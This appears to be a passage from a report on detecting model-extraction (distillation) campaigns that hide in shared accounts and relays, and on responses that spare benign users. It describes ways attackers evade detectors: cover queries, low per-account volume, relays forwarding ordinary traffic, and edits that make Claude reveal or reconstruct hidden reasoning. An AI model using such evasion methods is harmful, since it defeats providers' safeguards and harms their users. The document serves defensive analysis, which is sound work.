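Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside business hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it firmly opposed distortions of fact and smears against China, according to the Hong Kong television report *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (Now財經台).

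The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar allegations by the US government as groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. This general defense of distillation doesn't settle whether any company secretly forwarded its customers' requests.

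### Ordinary queries with a hidden use

In a mixed proxy network, a provider could still try to separate the laboratory's queries from everyone else's. That wouldn't work with a live relay, which collects the answers to its customers' own questions. Suppose two companies forward the same customer's question to Claude and pass on the answer. One deletes its copy of the answer, and the other adds it to a training set. The provider receives identical queries from both companies, and the misuse happens only after it has answered.

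If the operator saves every answer, every query is part of the extraction, so the attacker share ρ is 1. But if the operator forwards an ordinary selection of its customers' requests, the MMD is still zero, as it is for any attack whose queries match benign ones. A longer window doesn't help detect the attack. If the operator saves only a third of the answers, ρ falls to one third, but no one can tell from the queries which answers it saved.

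End-user identifiers don't solve this either. If Moonshot had attached a correct identifier to each request, the provider could have scored each customer separately and found them all ordinary. In the earlier examples, clearing nine of ten colleagues narrowed the search to the tenth, but on a relay's account the provider could correctly clear every end user while the extraction continued.

The low volume on each account also makes detection harder. At Moonshot's average rate, an account would take about 18 days to fill a window of 100 queries and almost nine months to fill one of 1,500. The operator could replace the account long before then.

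A selective relay may be easier to notice. DeepSeek's relayed requests came from people using programming tools, so they would contain far more code than Claude's traffic as a whole. But many honest customers also use Claude only for programming, so the provider would need to compare the relay with those customers. Xiaomi's replays may have been more distinctive, since Xiaomi also asked Claude to tidy up the conversations and grade answers.

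### The most coordinated benign group

When each account sends too few queries to judge on its own, a provider can look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar studied whether this works when only the queries connect the accounts.

In Khilar's setting, the provider monitors A accounts for a week. An attacker controls K of them and divides N queries among those K, so that each sends about as many as a typical benign account. The provider doesn't know K or which accounts the attacker controls. It has an embedding of every query and records of past weeks, and it aims to raise false alarms in at most 1% of weeks without an attack. In the main tests, K was 50 and N was about 1,640, so each attacking account sent about 33 queries a week.

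Benign accounts also behave alike sometimes. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's programs may send the same template from several accounts. A detector that searches for the most unusual group will therefore find one every week, so the provider has to decide how unusual a group must be before investigating it.

Let ψ(G) be the score that a detector gives to a group of accounts G. Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier as

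$$B_\alpha(A) = \inf\left\{\tau : \Pr\nolimits_0\left(\max_{G\ \text{benign}} \psi(G) \le \tau\right) \ge 1-\alpha\right\},$$

where Pr₀ is the probability in a week without an attack. To estimate it, the provider records the highest score of any benign group in each past week, then sets the threshold τ so that only a fraction α of those weekly records exceed it. A campaign triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than this.

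The threshold can be far above the usual score. In one test with 250 accounts and no attack, the group the detector picked had a median score of 1.27, but the threshold for 1% false alarms was 3.28. A campaign with a score of 3 would have gone undetected, even though it was much more coordinated than the typical benign group.

Khilar also simulated attacks on an image classifier by 20 of 100 accounts. A group of detectors caught every attack when benign users acted nearly independently, but caught none once a typical window contained a single cluster of ten benign accounts that sent half their queries from one narrow region. The attack had not changed, but the benign cluster was more concentrated than the attackers.

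### When an honest group sends the same traffic

The α/π limit on catching attackers on single accounts comes from Khilar's result about groups. Suppose that in a fraction π of attack-free weeks, K benign accounts send queries with the same joint distribution as the campaign's, independently of the week's other traffic. A week with the campaign then looks like an attack-free week in which the honest group appears. Any detector must raise alarms equally often in both, so

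$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign}) = \Pr\nolimits_0(\text{alarm}\mid\text{honest group}) \le \frac{\Pr_0(\text{alarm})}{\pi} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

The first inequality holds because the false alarms in weeks with the honest group can't outnumber all the false alarms.

For example, suppose such a group appears in 100 of 1,000 attack-free weeks, so π is 10%. A false-alarm limit of 1% allows ten alarms in those 1,000 weeks. Even if all ten fell in weeks with the honest group, the detector would flag that group only 10% of the time, so it would catch a matching campaign at most 10% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 9% of attack-free weeks.

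A legitimate routing service could be this honest group, because it also forwards many people's requests and its customers may ask the same things as a laboratory's customers. The limit doesn't apply to a provider that also has payment or network records.

### Comparing directions instead of volumes

Khilar's group detectors begin by turning each query into a list of numbers that describe its subject at several levels of detail. They add up these lists for each account and compare the total with normal traffic:

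$$y_a = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\frac{f_a - n_a\mu}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

Here f_a is the total for account a, n_a is its number of queries, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for a single benign query over the previous four weeks. If an account sends ordinary queries, y_a contains only random variation. If it keeps asking about mathematics, y_a points in a direction that corresponds to mathematics.

The simpler detector multiplies the lists of every pair of accounts and looks for a group with large products. Cover queries weaken this method. If half of each attacking account's queries are ordinary cover queries, its expected deviation halves, and the products between attacking accounts fall to a quarter. The calculation also includes each account's product with itself, so the detector can flag a student who asks only about chemistry, even if no other account resembles theirs.

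A second detector, called hollowed selection, leaves out each account's product with itself and scales all the lists to the same length, so that only their directions matter. If half the queries from each of fifty accounts are about mathematics, the accounts still deviate in roughly the same direction, although random variation makes the match less exact.

Both detectors then score their chosen group by comparing how concentrated it is on a broad subject with how concentrated it is on near-identical queries. Benign groups often send near-copies, so a group that shares a subject without many near-copies scores high. A third detector examines up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

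### Plain campaigns and honest benchmarks

Khilar developed the detectors on one period of WildChat conversations, fixed their settings, and then ran them once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often they raised alarms in those weeks. In every row except the first, an alarm counts only if the detector raised none on the same window without the added traffic.

| Traffic added to a week | Simpler detector | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
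|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated mathematics questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

A test that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns in the development period, even though it raised false alarms in 5.3% of attack-free windows. The group detectors picked up a signal that was almost absent from any single account.

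The detectors couldn't distinguish extraction from honest testing in benchmark runs that sent questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Khilar concludes that the detectors respond to a coordinated change of subject, so a reviewer would have to find out why the accounts were all asking about mathematics.

Hollowed selection did best against cover queries. With a different text encoder, it caught 89% of the campaigns in which half the prompts were ordinary, and it caught 96% when Khilar monitored all of a week's active accounts together. The results are encouraging, but they cover only 17 weeks, and coordination among benign accounts can change. By Khilar's measure, these accounts were barely more coordinated than chance in the development period but more than twice as coordinated as chance in the later one.

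#### Accounts that may contain several people

WildChat doesn't identify accounts, so Khilar treated each hashed IP address as an account. People on the same office or home network could therefore appear as one account, and a person who used two networks could appear as two.

Some of Khilar's benign "accounts" were probably shared for this reason, but nobody knows which ones, so the experiment can't show whether the detectors work better or worse on them. Combining several people's queries could hide one person's unusual interests, but it could also produce a mixture that no individual would send. WildChat also contains consumer conversations, which may differ from the traffic that companies send through an API.

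#### Small campaigns in large populations

The 50 attacking accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests, far more than a large provider should expect. When attackers held at most 2.5% of accounts, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target.

The simpler detector failed partly because it selected the wrong groups of accounts to score. As the population grew and the attackers' share of accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, it went from catching every campaign to catching none. When Khilar gave it the correct 50 accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size.

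Khilar largely fixed this for plain campaigns by examining up to 20 groups and choosing the thresholds afterwards. A provider would have to set the thresholds in advance, and under that condition the best version raised false alarms 5% of the time in populations of 5,000 or more. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would be at most 2.5% of the total at any provider with more than about 215,000 active accounts, so the relay could easily fall in the range where Khilar found nothing usable.

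#### The missing relay experiment

Khilar did not simulate relays. The closest comparison is the random prompts from real users, which all three detectors missed, but a relay forwards whole conversations rather than random pieces. Abrupt changes of subject might expose a relay that interleaves several customers' conversations on one account, but if it keeps each customer on one account, its traffic could look entirely normal.

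A relay also receives real users' prompts all the time, so it avoids a problem that limits other attackers. The campaigns that escaped all of Khilar's detectors taught a small model at most 42% as much as a plain campaign did, because the attacker couldn't obtain enough prompts that were both useful and similar to real users' prompts.

Those prompts may still be less useful than ones written for training. In one of Khilar's tests, a campaign took half its 3,000 prompts from real users' mathematics questions and the rest from their other conversations. It raised the small model's score by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for generated mathematics questions. A relay could compensate by using more prompts or, as DeepSeek allegedly did, by forwarding only requests from customers whose work it wants to learn from.

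### Payment, network and identity records

Evidence from outside the queries can connect accounts whose traffic looks ordinary. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

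For example, the biology reseller's account came from a randomly generated email address, and Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. This link connected the account to a known network without Anthropic having to judge the customers' questions.

A single link to a banned account leaves considerable doubt about whether an account belongs to a relay network. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to relay networks. If 40% of the relay accounts and 0.1% of the others share a payment card with a banned account, the provider will flag 400 relay accounts and 999 others, so only about 29% of the flagged accounts will belong to relay networks. If half of the flagged relay accounts, but only 5% of the other flagged accounts, also log in through a suspicious proxy, requiring both signs will leave 200 relay accounts and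 about 50 others, raising the share that belong to relay networks to 80%.

This improvement depends on the two signs being independent among honest accounts. A company whose former employee lost an account for misuse might still use the same payment card and network. Its remaining accounts would then show both signs for one innocent reason.

Honest shared accounts can also resemble reseller accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the security news site CyberInsider, it tells providers to look for signs such as business-scale traffic on consumer subscriptions, new accounts that hit their usage limits at once, activity around the clock, and accounts that appear at many network addresses. A team spread across three time zones could produce most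 of these signs by sharing one subscription, which may break the provider's rules but isn't extraction.

The advisory also describes premium subscriptions that Chinese companies buy in bulk and share among teams of developers. Everyone on such an account might be working on the same distillation project, leaving no benign users to protect. Network addresses alone wouldn't distinguish this team from an honest one.

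Attackers can hide much of this evidence. Anthropic says Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some distillation requests pass through third-party services that automatically obscure information about the user. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, whose payment and identity records describe their innocent owners.

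Links between accounts, when they can still be found, make it easier to identify an intermediary than its customers. Proving that one operator runs 20,000 accounts doesn't show which requests came from a laboratory. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to a specific organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one. It may also require an account holder to verify their identity, but a relay's account holder may be someone the relay's customers, including the laboratory, have never met.

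The provider must also show that someone kept the answers for training. Laboratories sometimes reveal this by using the same model to process the answers they collected. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, asked Claude to clean and grade its training data, and that SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed its transcripts. If a laboratory did this work with its own model, the provider would have no such record.

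Account records and query analysis are more useful together. In the experiment where Khilar started with 30% of the attacking accounts, the method added the 50 accounts whose deviations best matched those of the starting group. Shared payment cards or network addresses could identify that group. With 50 attacking accounts in total, 15 would be known and 35 still hidden, so if all 50 additions were new, at least 15 would belong to benign users. The list would therefore be a starting point for a review. Relay accounts with ordinary traffic might not match one another at all.

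Khilar also proposes a test in which the provider slows down a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether other accounts take over the work. This suits networks with automatic failover, which the US agencies' advisory describes. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work in this way, but an honest team with backup accounts also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time. A test with twelve one-week periods would also take almost three months and slow down every legitimate user in the group.

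## Responding without cutting off benign users

A provider that suspects a shared account can do anything from refusing one query to banning everyone on the account. The table lists seven responses and, for each, the people a mistake would harm and the evidence a provider should have before acting.

| Response | Who bears a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a query | Whoever sent it | The query looks like part of an attack by itself |
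| Delay or limit one end user | That user | A high score for one identifier |
| Block an identifier | Everyone who uses it | Strong evidence against it, and reason to think it belongs to one person |
| Ask the holder to investigate | The holder, and anyone it questions | An alert, with times and examples |
| Verify identity | Honest people who must hand over documents | Signs of resale, fraud or false details |
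| Give false or less useful answers | Everyone who gets them | Strong evidence about each query, if the answers are false |
| Ban the account | Everyone on it | Evidence that the holder runs the attack or won't stop it |

Refusing individual queries does the least harm to benign users, but it works only against queries that look suspicious on their own. At the mapping firm, refusing pictures without a traffic sign would block most of the script's queries and very few from the nine colleagues, but the tenth employee could get around this by switching to street photographs.

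Delaying answers inconveniences benign users more than it hinders an attacker's script. If the provider delayed every answer by ten seconds, a script collecting 3,000 answers one at a time would finish about eight hours later, while a pupil waiting for help would notice each pause. A daily limit works better where benign users send few queries. Pupils in the tutoring app ask about five questions a day, so a limit of 50 would hardly affect them, but it would stretch a 3,000-answer extraction under one identifier to 60 days. A daily limit fails at the mapping firm because every employee sends 1,000 pictures a day, and the tenth sends no more than the others even with the script running.

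Identity checks mainly show whether the account holder is real. For an organisation, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a legal name, address and registration number as well as a government photo ID. The mapping firm would pass, as would the owner of a stolen key. The checks are more useful against someone who keeps opening new accounts, because OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organisation.

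### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to GPT-5.

When the account holder sends end-user identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole account. It may delay an answer while it runs more checks, then either show the answer or end the request without one. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the rules. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and all later GPT-5 requests that carry it return an error.

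OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct. Suppose it blocks a pupil whose brother misused her login. Her tutoring company could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI also expects account holders to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. To OpenAI, correcting the mistake this way would look much like letting an attacker back in.

These steps currently cover biology and chemistry. OpenAI has a similar procedure for cybersecurity, in which it suspends a single user only after human review and warnings. Customers can ask its support staff to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. OpenAI doesn't mention model extraction in either procedure, but it appears to close accounts for it. Two customers have written on its forum that OpenAI gave "Distillation" as the reason, and neither mentions receiving a warning first.

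A warning with a deadline could suit a slow extraction attack. In seven days, the mapping firm's script would collect 5,600 answers, about 6% of the 100,000 in the earlier example. Waiting lets the attacker collect far more when the account belongs to a large network. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, it could have collected about 20 million answers during a week's notice.

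### False answers for everyone in the window

D-ADD returns a random label for a new picture when the ADD score for the account's latest 16 or 32 queries is too high. A benign user can therefore get a random label because of the attacker's queries, since the user's picture is only one of those scored and the attacker may have sent several of the others.

Suppose the provider set the threshold low enough that two attack pictures in a window of 16 triggered a random label. If the mapping firm's pictures arrived in random order, the script's pictures would get random labels 71% of the time and legitimate pictures 34% of the time. In a day, the script would get about 570 random labels and legitimate work would get about 3,100. With a higher threshold, D-ADD would spare the colleagues but give the script more correct labels.

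A random label can do more damage than a refusal, because the honest user doesn't know the label is wrong. The mapping firm might publish a map that shows a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker is more likely to notice, because if D-ADD draws a new random label each time, sending the same picture twice will often produce two different answers.

Mei and colleagues did not test an account shared by an attacker and a benign user. They measured the effect on benign users with attack-free traffic, and the protected models lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The nearest evidence is their earlier test, in which attackers who mixed genuine pictures into their queries got worse copies of the model than the genuine pictures alone would have given. D-ADD may have given the genuine pictures random labels too, but random labels on the thousands of other pictures could have been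 enough to ruin the copies.

Language-model providers can make answers less useful for training without making them false. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds. Anthropic says this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, because attackers use such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning.

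A provider can use measures like these without deciding which user of the account is the attacker, but they slightly inconvenience every affected customer. For example, a developer who wants to find out why an answer was wrong can't read the full reasoning. Attackers can also get around these measures. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning, then got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

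### Counting the people cut off

In the earlier example of 100,000 monitored accounts, the detector flagged 359, of which 59 contained an attacker. If each account has ten users and no account has more than one attacker, banning all 359 would remove 59 attackers and 3,531 other people. Of those other people, 3,000 use accounts with no attacker, and 531 share an account with an attacker.

The second check in the same example left 53 correct alerts and 15 false ones. The table shows how much that check would help and how much more the provider would gain by acting against one person on each account.

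| Response | Attackers removed | Other people removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all 359 flagged accounts | 59 | 3,531 |
| Ban the 68 accounts that remain after the second check | 53 | 627 |
| Block one identifier on each of those 68 accounts | Up to 53 | At least 15 |

The last row assumes that every account has correct identifiers. The provider would block 53 attackers only if it picked the right person on every account that had an attacker. Each wrong choice would block a colleague and leave the attacker with access.

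Banning an account cuts off more benign users than blocking only the attacker, and better detection can't remove that difference. If one person on a ten-person account is an attacker, banning the account also cuts off nine benign users, even if the detector never raises a false alarm.

These counts don't measure how much harm each removal does. An hour-long block may do someone very little harm, but a permanent ban can take away the records and tools that a whole business depends on.

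### Eleven million bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans. The number of appeals was about 3.5% of the number of bans. The number of reversals was about 11% of the number of appeals, or 0.4% of the number of bans.

Neither percentage measures how often bans are wrong. Someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so most unappealed bans may be correct. But honest users may also give up, miss the email or open an account elsewhere. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic reversed appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. If all unappealed bans were correct, the number would be closer to 42,000, and the published figures don't show where in that range the true number falls.

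Reversals are also an imperfect count of mistakes. Anthropic might restore an account because the customer promised to change, or reject a valid appeal because the customer couldn't prove their case. Some appeals in the first half of 2026 may concern earlier bans, and some may have been pending when the period ended.

The trend is equally hard to interpret. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans therefore rose almost eightfold in six months, and reversals rose from about 3% of appeals to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more carefully.

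For shared accounts, the largest gap in Anthropic's ban figures is the lack of a breakdown by reason, type of account or number of users. The figures cover every kind of violation, so readers can't tell how many bans were for distillation. They also can't tell whether a company with 60 users counts as one ban or 60.

### Organisations that lost access

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI provider cutting off a whole organisation because one member extracted the provider's model. Several companies have suddenly lost access, but the reasons are unknown or disputed.

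In the best-reported case, the 60 or more employees of a company called Belo lost access to Claude in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email cited a breach of its usage policy without giving details. Employees lost their conversation histories and the links between Claude and their other tools. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm. If so, the suspension cut off only benign users, like the 3,000 people in the example above.

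In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar suspension of about 70 users. The employee at first assumed the ban was personal and tried to remember what might have caused it. The company's administrators had received no warning either. The post gives no cause for the ban, and nobody has verified the post.

Two OpenAI customers have described bans for distillation, also without outside confirmation. In *Pro account and company organization both banned for "Distillation"*, GATHH writes that a travel company lost its account in June 2026 after a thief apparently used one of its keys. The company's charges had risen sharply within a short period on one day. Because the ban locked the company out, it couldn't disable the stolen key and had to ask OpenAI to do so.

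The other customer runs an app through which many people chat with language models. In *Account Deactivation*, a post about the ban, dima7711 asks OpenAI for examples of the suspicious requests, or even approximate times, to help trace and block any abusive users. If an attacker was using the app, the developer was probably best placed to identify them but had too little information to do so.

A much better-documented case involves JSTOR, a digital library that licenses scholarly journals to universities. In September 2010, a visitor to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began downloading JSTOR articles in bulk. JSTOR blocked the visitor's network address, but the downloads resumed from another, so JSTOR blocked the surrounding range of 256 addresses. It lifted the block after MIT's libraries said a guest was responsible and would probably not return. In October, a second burst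 of requests brought down several of JSTOR's servers, and JSTOR cut off the whole university for three days, according to MIT's *Report to the President* (2013).

After the three-day block, the downloading resumed in late November at a slower pace, which JSTOR's monitoring missed for about a month. JSTOR then blocked most of the addresses it associated with the building and sent junk files to the address the downloader seemed to be using. But the downloader's computer had another address outside the blocked range, and the downloads continued. They stopped only after MIT's engineers traced the connection to a laptop in a basement closet and the police arrested its owner, Aaron Swartz.

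JSTOR had a stronger reason to act immediately than a provider facing extraction usually has, because the downloads threatened its service to every other university. But the block cut off thousands of people and only interrupted the person it was meant to stop. MIT usually responded much more gently. It handled 65 cases of excessive use that academic year, and a warning email to the person responsible was almost always enough. Most cases of excessive downloading involved stolen logins, a problem the real user could fix by changing a password.

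### The holder's responsibility

A provider has good reasons to hold the account holder responsible for everyone who uses its key. The holder decides who gets access, collects any payment, and may be the only party with records of who sent each request. A holder that faced no consequences would have little reason to keep those records, and a dishonest one could blame every attack on an unnamed user. OpenAI may close an account for sharing keys in ways that violate its terms. It also warns that an organisation whose users repeatedly break its rules can lose access entirely, even though OpenAI can block users individually.

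The other people on the account don't have the account holder's powers. A surveyor at the mapping firm can't read a colleague's requests, replace the key or require everyone to log in. Banning the surveyor along with the colleague puts pressure on the firm, but the surveyor can't prevent the ban.

In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer argues that OpenAI should have the model refuse users' bad requests instead of shutting off the developer who serves those users. This approach works less well against extraction, where there may be no single request that the model ought to refuse.

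Collective bans also let one person get everyone else banned. An office that sends 300 honest queries a day would reach a 5% attack share if one disgruntled employee added 16 queries from a well-known extraction template. A rival trying to shut down the tutoring app would need to send about 5,300 a day to reach the same share, which a script could still do easily if the app sets no limits. If the provider blocks individual identifiers instead, a saboteur mostly risks only their own access.

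It seems fairest to hold the account holder responsible only for what it can do, such as protecting the key, keeping records and responding to warnings. Banning the whole account is easier to defend when the holder runs the attack, ignores repeated warnings or keeps letting the same attacker return. If a provider expects the holder to investigate, it must also tell the holder what to look for. OpenAI says end-user identifiers let it give account holders more actionable feedback about violations, but holders that don't send identifiers need at least the times of the suspicious requests.

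Deadlines need some flexibility too. JSTOR emailed MIT's libraries on 26 and 27 December 2010, but the staff were on holiday or unpaid leave and did not see the emails until 3 January. A seven-day deadline would already have passed. MIT had cooperated in the earlier incidents, so the lack of a reply was not evidence that MIT was protecting the downloader.

### A choice for ten people

Suppose the provider's detector flags the mapping firm, whose ten employees share one key and send no identifiers. The provider doesn't know about the script. If the detector's alerts are as reliable as those in the earlier example, the chance that an attacker is using the firm's account is about one in six.

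A week-long ban would prevent 5,600 attack answers if the script exists, or about 920 on average given the five-in-six chance that it doesn't. Honest employees would lose about 69 days of access between them, so the ban would prevent about 13 attack answers for each day lost. That is a poor trade, since a good copy takes around 100,000 answers.

If a second check raised the chance of an attacker to 78%, as in the earlier example, the figure would rise to about 68 answers per lost day. That is still a small part of what the attacker needs, so the provider can take a week to find out more.

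The provider should first send the firm the times of the suspicious requests and a few of the pictures. Meanwhile, it can refuse and log pictures that contain no traffic sign. It should also ask the firm to cancel the shared key and give each employee a new one, which would shut out anyone who stole the old key and let the provider score each employee separately.

If the suspicious pictures stop, the provider can leave the account open and keep watching. The pictures may have come from a stolen key, or from an employee who then got scared. If the pictures continue under one employee's key, about 80% of that key's traffic will come from the script, and the provider can suspend the key while the other nine people keep working. The firm can then ask that employee for an explanation, and the provider can restore the key if the pictures were a legitimate test of the model.

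If the firm doesn't reply, the provider should try another contact before suspending the account, and make the suspension temporary so that a late reply can still reverse it. If the suspicious pictures instead come from all ten keys, the firm itself may be copying the model, and the provider would have better grounds for a ban.

If there were evidence that the account belonged to a relay network, the provider would have reason to suspend it before asking questions. A week's notice would give the operator time to collect answers through thousands of other accounts and prepare replacements.
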